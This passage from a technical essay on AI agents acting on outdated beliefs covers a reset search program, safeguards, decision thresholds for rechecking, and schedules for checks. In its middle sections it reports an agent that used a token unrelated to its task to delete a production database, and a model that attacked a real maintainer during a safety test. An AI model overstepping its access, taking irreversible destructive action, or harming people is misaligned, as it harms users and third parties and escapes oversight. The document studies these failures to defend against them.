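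Suppose `reset` empties the database named in the configuration file, and the instructions allow it only on the development database. The target is either development or production. The agent's belief about the target is development, production or unknown. Four events matter:

| Event | Effect on the target | Effect on the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the configuration | None | Becomes the current target |
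| Someone switches to the release branch | Becomes production | None |
| Someone switches to the main branch | Becomes development | None |
| The agent runs `reset`, if it believes the target is development | Its data disappears | None |

This short Python program tries every order of events, shortest first, and stops if a reset reaches production:

```python
from collections import deque

def events(state):
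    target, belief = state
    yield "read configuration", (target, target)
    yield "switch to release branch", ("production", belief)
    yield "switch to main branch", ("development", belief)
    if belief == "development":
        yield "reset", state

def search(start):
    queue, seen = deque([(start, [])]), {start}
    while queue:
        state, path = queue.popleft()
        for event, new in events(state):
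            if event == "reset" and state[0] == "production":
                return path + [event]
            if new not in seen:
                seen.add(new)
                queue.append((new, path + [event]))
    return None

print(search(("development", "unknown")))
```

The printed sequence is "read configuration", "switch to release branch", "reset". After the second event, the target is production but the agent still believes it is development, so the reset causes harm. Of the six combinations of target and belief, this is the only one that allows a harmful reset. If the agent believes the target is production when it is really development, it declines a harmless reset.

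The program allows a branch switch at any moment, even if the team has agreed not to switch during a job. Rushby leaves his rules similarly loose so that the search covers everything that can happen in reality, and more. If it finds no error, the real system has none either. When a reported path could never occur, the builder can add the missing restriction.

Making small changes to the program tests repairs with little effort. Suppose only the agent can switch branches, and its belief becomes "unknown" whenever it switches. The search then finds no harmful path. If a colleague can also switch branches without telling the agent, the search finds the harmful path again. Requiring the agent to read the configuration before each reset doesn't remove this path, because the colleague can switch branches between the reading and the reset.

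Rushby tested a remedy for a forgetful pilot. He represented forgetting with an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, then added a light that shows whether the capture is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, belief and machine always match when the pilot acts. But his program treats checking and acting as one step, so nothing can change between them. An agent usually checks and acts in two tool calls, so a program that models an agent should treat them as separate events.

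The forgetful pilot is nonetheless a useful idea for language models, which can ignore a correct reading still in their context. The equivalent in the reset program is an event that can change the agent's belief to "development" at any time. If the search still finds no way to empty the production database after this event is added, the design does not depend on the model remembering which environment it is in.

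A search like this shows that an error is possible, but not how often it happens. It also covers only the modes that someone has listed. Rushby acknowledges that his method represents a small part of human thinking and can't detect problems such as those caused by overloaded attention. The same limit applies to agents, so a builder still needs the test runs.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. In place of `reset`, the builder could offer `reset_development`, which can reach only one database. Andre and Degani warn designers that adding modes can make a product less useful. But each separate command takes up space in the context and gives the model another similar name to confuse. If two versions share no code, someone may fix a fault in one and forget the other. A dry-run mode is often worth keeping because it rehearses the command that will later run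 for real.

Another way to remove a hidden mode is to make every command name its target, as in `reset --target development`, and fail if the target is missing. This takes fairly little work and makes the agent's log much easier to read, but it breaks existing scripts, and the agent can still name the wrong target. The name must also always refer to the same database. If the program looks up "development" in a file that changes with the branch, the hidden mode is still there.

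Separate credentials for each environment protect against more mistakes. If the agent's credential opens only the development database, an attempt to reset the production database fails regardless of which environment the agent believes it is in. However, someone has to issue, store and replace these credentials, and a legitimate job that crosses environments, such as copying sample data from production to staging, needs separate access arrangements. The protection also disappears if the agent can find a more powerful credential.

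Lastly, designers can make a dangerous mode expire unless someone renews it, which suits modes that people turn on and forget. The driver had overridden his cruise control for about 10 minutes, so a five-minute limit would have prevented the jolt. A 15-minute limit on live delivery would not have helped the billing agent, because the invoices went out nine minutes after the colleague switched it on. A limit can also interrupt a long job, and people may renew the mode out of habit. Expiry is an indirect mode change, so the system should return to the safer setting and announce the change more clearly than the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver did.

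The remedies protect `reset` against different errors:

| Remedy | The target changes after the agent reads it | The agent never checks the target | The agent asks for production by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that reaches only development | Prevents harm | Prevents harm | Prevents harm |
| The target named in every command | Prevents harm if the agent names development | Prevents harm if the agent names development | No protection |
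| A credential that opens only development | Prevents harm | Prevents harm | Prevents harm |
| A production mode that lapses | Helps only after it lapses | Helps only after it lapses | Helps only after it lapses |

Separate credentials are probably worth the trouble for anything that can't be undone. Adding named targets makes sense almost everywhere, while time limits work best for temporarily raised permissions.

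### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The incident probably involved no outdated fact, though it resembles the DataTalks.Club loss. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

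The agent needed an access token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete command that identified the volume only by an ID. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased Railway's built-in backups of the volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

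According to Crane, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. If so, checking which environment the volume belonged to could have prevented the deletion.

The mistake is also the reverse of the hidden modes in the earlier examples, where a setting changed what a command did and the agent missed it. Here, the agent apparently assumed that working in staging would limit the delete command, but it did not. A list of modes should therefore also name the dangerous commands that each mode does not restrict.

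The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. It wrote the explanation afterward, when asked why it had done it, and a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. Futurism also notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The log could confirm part of the explanation by showing whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but it could not confirm that the agent "guessed" anything. Crane published the delete command and the explanation, but not the earlier calls.

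Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access and can't be restricted to a single environment. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a project and an environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both accounts support separate credentials as a remedy. A token limited to staging should have blocked this deletion, but the customer didn't know about that option.

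The command named its target, but this was not enough because the ID was a string of characters that gave no hint of the environment. A name such as "pocketos-production" would at least have shown the agent the word "production".

Abdelwahab also describes a difference that the agent and Crane probably didn't know about. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay gives a person time to notice that an agent has chosen the wrong volume, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

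Railway also offers a separate connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens that are never stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through this connection because its set of tools is fixed. That is too strong as a general reassurance, because the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by using a stored token. A new connection offers little protection while an old token with full access is still on the disk.

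### Mistaking a real system for a test

Agents also acted on real systems during several safety evaluations in 2026, and may have taken them for simulated ones. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had good reason to, because its instructions placed it in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a UK AI Security Institute test, by contrast, the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model attacked a real software maintainer while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation safely and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and uninvolved. The attack rate did not fall,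 even though the model, when asked separately, increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Mode confusion therefore does not explain every harmful act, and the mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is another reason to be cautious about the PocketOS agent's explanation. The recreated runs were simulated, which the models sometimes suspected, but the researchers think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents to poor operational security, biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, call it "prudent to behave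 as if the consequences may be real," and an agent that reliably did so would not need to know whether it was in a test.

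## Deciding whether to check again before an action

A builder can give `reset` a credential that opens only one database, but many assumptions have no such safeguard. In their October 2026 paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues consider an agent that ships parcels and must either trust the address it has on file or confirm it first. The user supplied the address, the agent stored it sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. The agent should send routine printed documents without checking, because confirming the address takes more effort than the risk of losing them justifies. It should confirm the address before shipping anything valuable, and should not ship if it can't.

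The stored address is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on its age, source or confidence will give the same answer for both parcels, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

The age of information is also hard to interpret by itself, because facts go out of date at very different speeds, as the scenarios in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* illustrate. Even an agent that knows a record has changed may still not know whether its action is safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a data snapshot whose version number goes up after either a routine audit update or a failed validation, though only the failed validation can make the snapshot unsafe to release.

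*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) points out that a rule that checks only uncertain beliefs never finds the errors an agent is sure about. If ten beliefs are wrong and the agent is confident about four of them, such a rule can find at most six.

The decision depends on five quantities, with all the costs in the same unit:

- *p*, the premise error probability: the chance that the premise is false
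- *θ*, the cost of error: what it costs to go ahead when the premise is false
- *c*, the cost of a check
- *r*, the reliability of a check: the chance that it gives the right answer, whether the premise is true or false
- *κ*, the cost of declining: what it costs to leave the action undone or hand it to a person

### Proceed, check or decline

Without a check, going ahead costs *θp* on average and declining costs *κ*. The agent should take the cheaper option, so its expected cost is

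$$V_{\text{now}} = \min(\theta p,\ \kappa)$$

A check either confirms the premise or refutes it. It confirms when it is right about a true premise or wrong about a false one, which has a total probability of

$$\pi = (1-p)r + p(1-r)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the premise is false after each result:

$$p^{+} = \frac{p(1-r)}{\pi}\ \text{ if confirmed}, \qquad p^{-} = \frac{pr}{1-\pi}\ \text{ if refuted}$$

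If the check is better than a coin toss, a confirmation lowers the probability of error and a refutation raises it. The agent then again takes the cheaper option, so checking first costs

$$V_{\text{check}} = c + \pi\min(\theta p^{+},\kappa) + (1-\pi)\min(\theta p^{-},\kappa)$$

Checking is worthwhile when this is less than $V_{\text{now}}$. Suppose the cost of error starts near zero and rises while everything else stays the same. At first, errors are so cheap that the agent would go ahead even after a refutation. At the other extreme, they are so expensive that it would decline even after a confirmation. In both cases it would pay for a result and then ignore it. Only in between does the agent follow the check, going ahead if it confirms and declining if it refutes. Comparing the cost of doing that with the cost of going ahead at once, and then with the cost of declining at once, gives two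 thresholds:

$$\theta_1 = \frac{c+(1-\pi)\kappa}{pr}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\pi\kappa - c}{p(1-r)}$$

The agent should proceed below $\theta_1$, check between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and decline above $\theta_2$. If the loss from checking exceeds $\kappa(\pi+r-1)$, the middle range disappears, so the agent should never check.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove this three-part result. Its least obvious consequence is that higher stakes don't always justify more checking. If the check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, the agent should decline the action without running the check.

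Doctors have used similar reasoning since the 1970s. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer proposed for cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor rules the disease out if its probability is below the first threshold, tests if it is between the two, and treats if it is above the second. The thresholds here apply instead to how bad a mistake would be.

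### A parcel with a 5% chance of a wrong address

Suppose the stored address is wrong with a probability of 0.05. Confirming it costs 1, declining costs 10, and the check is right 90% of the time. The check then confirms the address with a probability of 0.86. The chance of a wrong address falls to about 0.6% after a confirmation and rises to about 32% after a refutation. The thresholds are

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+0.14\times10}{0.05\times0.9} \approx 53, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{0.86\times10-1}{0.05\times0.1} = 1{,}520$$

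The table shows the average cost of each choice for four parcels, assuming that the agent makes the best use of the check's result:

| Cost of sending to a wrong address | Send now | Check first | Decline now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Send |
| 100 | 5 | 2.9 | 10 | Check |
| 500 | 25 | 4.9 | 10 | Check |
| 5,000 | 250 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

With a perfect check, the average cost is 1.5, which is 1 for the check plus the cost of declining to send in the 5% of cases where the address is wrong. Sending at once costs 0.05*θ* on average, so checking becomes worthwhile at an error cost of 30. It remains worthwhile at any higher error cost, because a confirmed address is certain to be right. Even a perfect check is not worthwhile if it costs more than 9.5, because it saves the cost of declining only in the 95% of cases where the address is correct.

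In these two examples, reliability matters more when the action is expensive. Raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the first threshold only from 53 to 32, but raises the second from 1,520 to almost 17,000.

The first row of the table also shows why a check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Before the check, sending the parcel has an expected loss of 1. A confirmation lowers this to about 0.12, and a refutation raises it to about 6.4, which is still less than the loss from declining. The agent sends the parcel either way, so the average of the two losses, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still exactly 1. The agent has learned something about the address, but it has spent resources on the check without reducing its expected loss.

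Wang, Wang and colleagues show that this holds for any fixed action, so a gate that scored checks by how much they reduced the risk of that action would never run a check. They credit the principle to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies it to medical tests, calling a test useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* also failed this requirement, because they could only agree with the receiver.

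Two checks can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. For the parcel in the last row, a single confirmation would not justify sending it. But if a second check has the same price and reliability, and its errors are independent of the first, then sending after two confirmations is better than declining for error costs up to about 11,700. A second lookup in the same outdated address book would not be independent.

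### AMV-Guard in two simulated environments

Wang, Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a gate between planning and execution. A language model and a set of rules based on the tools' descriptions first list the action's premises. A statistical model then estimates the probability that each is wrong. The gate runs the check with the highest positive value, updates its estimates and repeats. If no single check is worthwhile, it searches for a useful pair of checks. In one comparison on development data, adding this search raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17% to 100%.

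When no further check is worth running, the gate either allows or blocks the action. It is stricter than the simple formula because it also requires the remaining probability of harm to be at most 5%. If the checks show that a premise is almost certainly false, the gate returns the new information to the agent, which can plan again.

The researchers tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for sending messages and changing device settings. An agent first built up a memory of the environment, and the researchers then changed some facts without telling it. They paused the agent when it first proposed an action that would change something. In some cases, checks were unavailable, unreliable or contradictory. In a second test, the researchers used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, but transferred only the decision rule, with one combined premise and one combined check for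 each action.

In the table, the static policy has the same information as AMV-Guard but doesn't choose new checks in response to earlier results. The ToolSandbox harm and approval figures exclude cases where the agent's first action was already wrong for reasons other than an outdated premise.

| Policy | Harmful approved actions | Safe first proposals carried out | Cases with an approved action | Tasks completed | Mean cost of checks |
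|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox: always check | 23.7% | 100% | 62.7% | 74.6% | 1.98 |
| ToolSandbox: static | 0% | 100% | 38.8% | 72.3% | 1.84 |
| ToolSandbox: AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.2% | 73.9% | 1.22 |
| AppWorld: always proceed | 19.0% | 100% | 100% | 35.5% | 0 |
| AppWorld: always check | 6.3% | 54.7% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
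| AppWorld: static | 8.4% | 72.6% | 59.5% | 30.5% | 2.66 |
| AppWorld: AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% | 57.4% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

The always-check policy still caused harm in ToolSandbox because checks can be wrong and the policy acted on whatever they reported. Suppose two thirds of proposed actions rest on a false premise, which is close to the rate of harmful proposals in this test. If a check that is right 70% of the time confirms a premise, there is still a 46% chance that the premise is false. AMV-Guard would then decline to act or look for better evidence, but the always-check policy went ahead because it had no final test of the remaining risk. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of that final test as well as of choosing checks carefully. The static policy also had the test and reached zero harm, so the clearest gain from adaptive checking is the 34% reduction in cost.

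AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases because only a third of the agent's first proposals were safe. It approved all of the safe ones, and approving far more first proposals would have meant approving harmful ones. The other approvals were for new proposals that the agent made after learning what had changed. In another 32% of cases, the agent finished without needing an approved action, perhaps because the setting it meant to change already had the right value. AMV-Guard declined in the remaining 24%.

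The zero excludes harmful actions caused by errors in planning or in understanding the request. With those included, harmful actions occurred in 7% of all ToolSandbox runs. The figure was 16% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, which completed 70% of tasks with the gate and 77% without it. The training and test cases contained the same kinds of hidden change, which probably made the probabilities easier to estimate than they would be in a real company.

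The AppWorld results are a better guide to how much performance might drop in an unfamiliar setting. The gate reduced harm by more than half, but it blocked three in ten safe actions and the agent completed fewer tasks. With only 100 tasks, the small differences between AMV-Guard and the static policy could easily be due to chance.

Another ToolSandbox experiment kept the action and evidence the same and changed only the cost of a mistake. When the cost was high, the rules performed very differently:

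| Rule | Cases checked | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | 62.8% | 0% |
| AMV-Guard without the cost of error | 15.8% | 64.2% |
| Check according to age | 0% | 66.4% |
| Check according to uncertainty | 100% | 28.2% |

At the medium cost, however, AMV-Guard itself carried out harmful actions in 64.2% of cases, because its settings allowed losses of that size. If a builder sets the cost of error too low, the gate will approve harmful actions with no sign of a fault.

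### Simpler rules

Estimating five quantities for every action is a lot of work, and a builder may prefer a rule that needs fewer of them.

One rule is to check before any irreversible action. This rule roughly measures how much harm an error would do and ignores the other four quantities. It is still a sensible default, but it can be hard to apply. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They found that the right class often depends on the tool's arguments, on whether someone saved the previous state, and on what happened afterwards. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. Text typed into a plain form came back when they reopened a closed tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

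Many tools carry standard hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", which a harness could use to apply the rule automatically. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes, the classes differed from their own labels for 118 of 481 tools. The mismatches could come from errors in the hints or in the labels, which the researchers drafted with AI help. When one of them reviewed 148 tools, only 75 of the labels matched. Either way, a builder should read the list of irreversible tools before relying on it.

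Two experiments suggest that even crude gates can reduce unwanted changes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate on irreversible actions cut this over-correction by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the accusation. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that blocked every command that would change data until the agent had recorded a successful verification. Unauthorised changes fell from 4.3% to zero, with no clear effect on task success (0.490 with the gate and 0.462 without). However, a verified fact could still become outdated before the command runs.

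Before an action, an agent should check everything the action depends on, including modes, rather than only the command's arguments. Checking only the arguments would catch a wrong address or an old customer ID. It would miss the delivery setting in the billing example, because `send_invoices` doesn't take the setting as an argument. It would also miss the configuration file that determines which database a script empties.

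That broader rule still requires a list of dependencies. In AMV-Guard's tests, rules written from tool descriptions found every critical premise for familiar tools but only 13% for unfamiliar kinds of tools, while a language model found 96% for the unfamiliar ones. The gate can't check a premise that is missing from its list, and in the test with unfamiliar tools it approved harmful actions in about 8% of cases.

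Song and Cai provide some support for using dependencies to choose checks. Their GPT-4o mini agent chose which beliefs to check by combining four signals: importance to the task, relevance to the next action, age and the agent's own uncertainty. In a simulated set of interdependent tools, 43% of its beliefs were correct at the end. This fell to 27% without the importance signal, 31% without relevance and about 41% without age. Removing the uncertainty signal raised it to 49%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check used a step that the agent could have used for the task, so more correct beliefs did not always help it finish.

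One option is to let the model decide whether to check again. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could tell when not to act. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a record that contradicted another. The agent should act in one version and decline or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average across models was 45.7%.

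The models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks where an action would change something, no better than the 61.8% in tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop emerged only partway through a task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result. These tests measured whether models declined to act, not whether they checked again, but they give little support for leaving the decision to check again entirely to the model.

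Models can make much better decisions when given explicit probabilities. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could guess at once or open a box first, which reduced the value of the prize. It followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. On factual questions where the model could choose to search for information, adding estimated probabilities raised the average score only from 0.283 to 0.293. If the harness already has the probabilities and penalties, it can calculate the best choice itself, and the model's reasoning is then more useful for listing premises.

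A builder can also combine fixed rules with estimates. *Think Before You Act* (2026) checks facts about tool state with ordinary code and uses a separate model to judge the conversation. Across eleven agents, this improved results fairly consistently on telecom support tasks but had mixed effects on airline tasks.

### Checks that need no probabilities

Some checks use so few resources that a builder can run them before every action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested ordinary code that inspects an agent's shell commands and file edits before they take effect.

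For shell commands, the code checks that the syntax is valid, that the program exists and that it accepts the options given. On a set of 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from real options that the code failed to extract from the tools' help text. Althoubi reduced the false alarm rate to 7% by ignoring one ambiguous type of option, and suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check but only warning about suspicious options. A typical check took 2.55 milliseconds once the tool's options were in memory.

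Stale beliefs can cause an agent to edit the wrong part of a file. If an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit runs, the agent will overwrite the wrong lines without an error. In 640 test edits, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place when the code refused missing or ambiguous matches, because the edit either found the text at its new position or failed. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when nothing had moved, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

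Althoubi also built a guard that refuses an edit when it can't find one clear match. It made one unnoticed error in 8,320 trials, but it successfully applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive method. This is usually a good tradeoff for an agent, because recovering from a refused edit takes little more than reading the file again, which is easy to do.

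These checks test only whether an action can run as written. The command that emptied the production database in the Backslash experiment had valid syntax and named a real script, so it would have passed. Althoubi created the errors artificially and tried only 51 real model outputs, all of which were valid. The study therefore shows which kinds of error the code can catch, but not how many it would prevent in daily use.

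### Where the numbers would come from

The premise error probability is the hardest of the five quantities to obtain. Wang, Wang and colleagues estimated it with logistic regression from the age and source of each stored fact, the number of entries that supported or contradicted it, its recorded confidence and similar details. The average gap between predicted and observed error rates was 0.082 with this method, compared with 0.319 for raw confidence. When the gate used raw confidence, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 66% of cases.

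Ding and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often it had been right on earlier questions, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. Both methods need past cases with known answers. A simulator supplies these without extra work, but a company would have to collect them, for example by comparing each reading of a setting with the setting's change history. If nobody changed the setting during 60 similar jobs, the true chance of a change during a job could still be as high as 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit). A setting is also more likely to have changed the longer ago it was read, so a single average may be too low for old readings.

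The loss assigned to each outcome is partly a matter of judgement. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to set it by hand, and their simulators don't measure harms such as a damaged reputation. Whoever sets the loss also decides how much a customer's trouble counts against an employee's time, so they should write the figures down where others can question them.

The decision often doesn't require precise numbers. For the parcel with an error cost of 500, checking is the best choice at any error probability between about 0.5% and 14%. The range is even wider for the billing agent. Suppose the delivery setting changes during one job in 200, reading it again uses the equivalent of 0.01 minutes of staff time, the reading is wrong once in 100 times, and declining takes up five minutes of the manager's time. Checking is then worthwhile if a wrong batch of invoices would create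 anywhere from 17 minutes to about 1,600 hours of work. The agent should read the setting again before it sends the invoices, although the setting could still change between that reading and the send.

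## Scheduling checks over long runs and inherited notes

An agent shipping one parcel can decide whether a single check is worth the time by considering the mistake it might prevent. But an agent that works for a thousand steps, or starts from an earlier session's notes, may rely on dozens of stored facts and have time to check only a few. For example, the billing agent might inherit forty lines of notes from last month, including the delivery setting, the folder with the customer list and the tax rate. It would have to decide which fact to check first and when to stop checking.

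Pilots face the same problem with cockpit instruments, and search engines face it with web pages.

### How often to look at a dial

In the 1960s, John Senders used the sampling theorem to work out how often a person must look at an instrument to keep track of it. Under the theorem, reconstructing a wave takes at least two readings per cycle. If the fastest part of a pointer's movement has a frequency of *W* cycles per second, the observer therefore needs at least 2*W* looks per second. A pointer with a *W* of 0.32 needs a look about every 1.6 seconds.

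Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) report in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* that five students watching four dials looked at each one at a rate of 0.05 + 2.44*W*, close to the prediction. In later experiments with six dials, two of them very slow, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61*W*. By that formula, people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary and at the fastest about half as often as necessary. One possible reason for the extra looks is that they forgot what the slow dials had shown. An agent with the old reading still in its context doesn't have that reason to look again.

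Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and an eye tracker, and got similar rates. People did not look at regular intervals, and the chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) had proposed models of this kind, in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading. An agent could likewise recheck a disk sooner if it was last seen 95% full than if it was 40% full.

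The 2*W* rule assumes that every dial matters equally and that the observer wants to follow its whole movement. Carbonell's model drops the first assumption and has the observer look at the dial with the highest risk, which is the harm from its pointer passing a limit multiplied by the probability that it will. That probability grows with the time since the observer last looked.

Sheridan's work added a price for looking. The tradeoff is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose each check costs *c*, and the expected loss per minute from using an old reading grows by *a* for every minute since the check. With a check every *T* minutes, the average cost per minute is

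$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

A check that uses four times the resources should therefore happen half as often. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, gave people a harder version of this task that penalized them for each sample and for their average squared error. People tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long ones were optimal.

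### Keeping copies of web pages fresh

A search engine keeps copies of pages that change without notice, and it can revisit only some of them each day. In 2000, Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how to divide the visits. They assumed that each page changes at random moments with a known average rate *λ*, so a copy is still current after a time *t* with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the search engine refreshes the copy at regular intervals, *f* times a day, the copy is current for this share of the time:

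$$F = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda/f}}{\lambda/f}$$

A page refreshed at regular intervals, as often as it changes, is current only 63% of the time. Picking pages to refresh at random would lower that to 50%. Reaching 80% with regular refreshes takes a little more than two refreshes per change.

Their central result concerns pages that change at different speeds. It seems sensible to visit a page more often if it changes more often, but they proved that visiting in proportion to the rate of change is always worse than visiting every page equally often. In their example, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day in total. The last column below comes from putting their visit rates into the formula:

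| Visits per day to a page that changes | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | Copies current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to changes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.5% |
| Best possible | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 | 37.4% |

The best plan skips the page that changes fastest, because a fresh copy of it goes out of date almost at once and the visit is more useful on another page. But visiting every page equally often comes within a point of the best plan here, so a builder who doesn't know how fast each page changes may lose little by doing that.

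These conclusions depend on the goal. If the goal is to keep the average age of outdated copies low, Cho and Garcia-Molina find that the search engine should visit pages that change often slightly more than pages that change slowly. Pandey (2003), in *Proportional vs. Uniform*, instead measures the information gained from each update, and proves that by this measure, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change is always better than visiting them all equally often.

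The theory also assumes that all pages are equally important and that changes are random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of randomness by visiting about 720,000 pages daily for four months, and found that it fit well for pages with enough recorded changes. It would fit less well for a delivery setting that someone in accounts switches at the end of every month.

An agent has an advantage over a search engine because it needs a fact to be right only when it acts on it, while a search engine needs its copies to be current all the time because anyone might search at any moment. If a fact changes too fast to track, as a stock price does, the agent can leave it off the schedule and read it immediately before each use, never relying on a stored value.

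### Intervals, expiry times and events

A builder has roughly four ways to schedule the remaining checks:

| Rule | What starts a check | What the builder needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A clock or a count of steps | Very little | Spends as many checks on trivial facts as on dangerous ones |
| Expiry time | The fact reaches a set age | How long each kind of fact usually lasts | Fails when the expected lifetime is wrong |
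| Event | Something happens that could have changed the fact | Which events affect which facts | Misses changes that come with no event |
| Price | The expected benefit exceeds the value of the steps it takes | Rates of change, losses and how often the agent uses each fact | Needs many estimates |

The harness should track elapsed time for the first two, since the TicToc tests suggest that models are poor at judging when enough time has passed to make a new check worthwhile. When many items have separate check intervals, their checks can also fall due at the same time. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) notes this problem for web crawlers, which need enough capacity for the busiest moment even if the average load is low.

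Using events to decide when an agent should recheck facts often takes the least work, because the harness can detect many of them. In the Backslash experiment, a branch switch changed which database a configuration file named. A harness could store the branch name with every fact the agent reads from the project folder, compare it with the current branch before each tool call, and mark all those facts as unchecked if the two differ. It could also mark facts as unchecked after the agent unpacks an archive or approves a template. The harness would need a list of what each event can affect, and making that list is the hard part, as the changed import line showed.

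Event notices are useful even when they miss some changes. Suppose a setting changes once in 100 steps on average and never changes back. After 50 steps without a check, the chance that it has changed is about 39%. If notices report 90% of changes and none has arrived, the chance is only about 5%, so the agent can wait much longer before checking. This assumes notices miss changes at random. If they always miss changes made through the web dashboard, a lack of notices is no evidence against those changes. A false alarm is less serious, since it usually causes only one unnecessary check.

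### How ERRAND prices a check

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) presents a scheduler that treats each check as an errand competing with the agent's real work for the same steps. The scheduler runs as ordinary code and makes no model calls.

**Doubt grows between checks.** For each fact, the scheduler keeps a probability *q* that the fact no longer holds as recorded. This is the premise error probability from the parcel example, except that it now changes with time. A fact can change away from its recorded value, at a rate of *λ* per step, and also change back, at a rate of *μ*. With no new evidence, the doubt drifts towards a long-run level $q_\infty$:

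$$q(t+\Delta) = q_\infty + \big(q(t)-q_\infty\big)\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

If both rates are 0.01, the long-run level is 0.5, because the fact spends half its time at each value. Doubt that starts at zero reaches 0.5 × (1 − *e*⁻¹), or about 0.32, after 50 steps.

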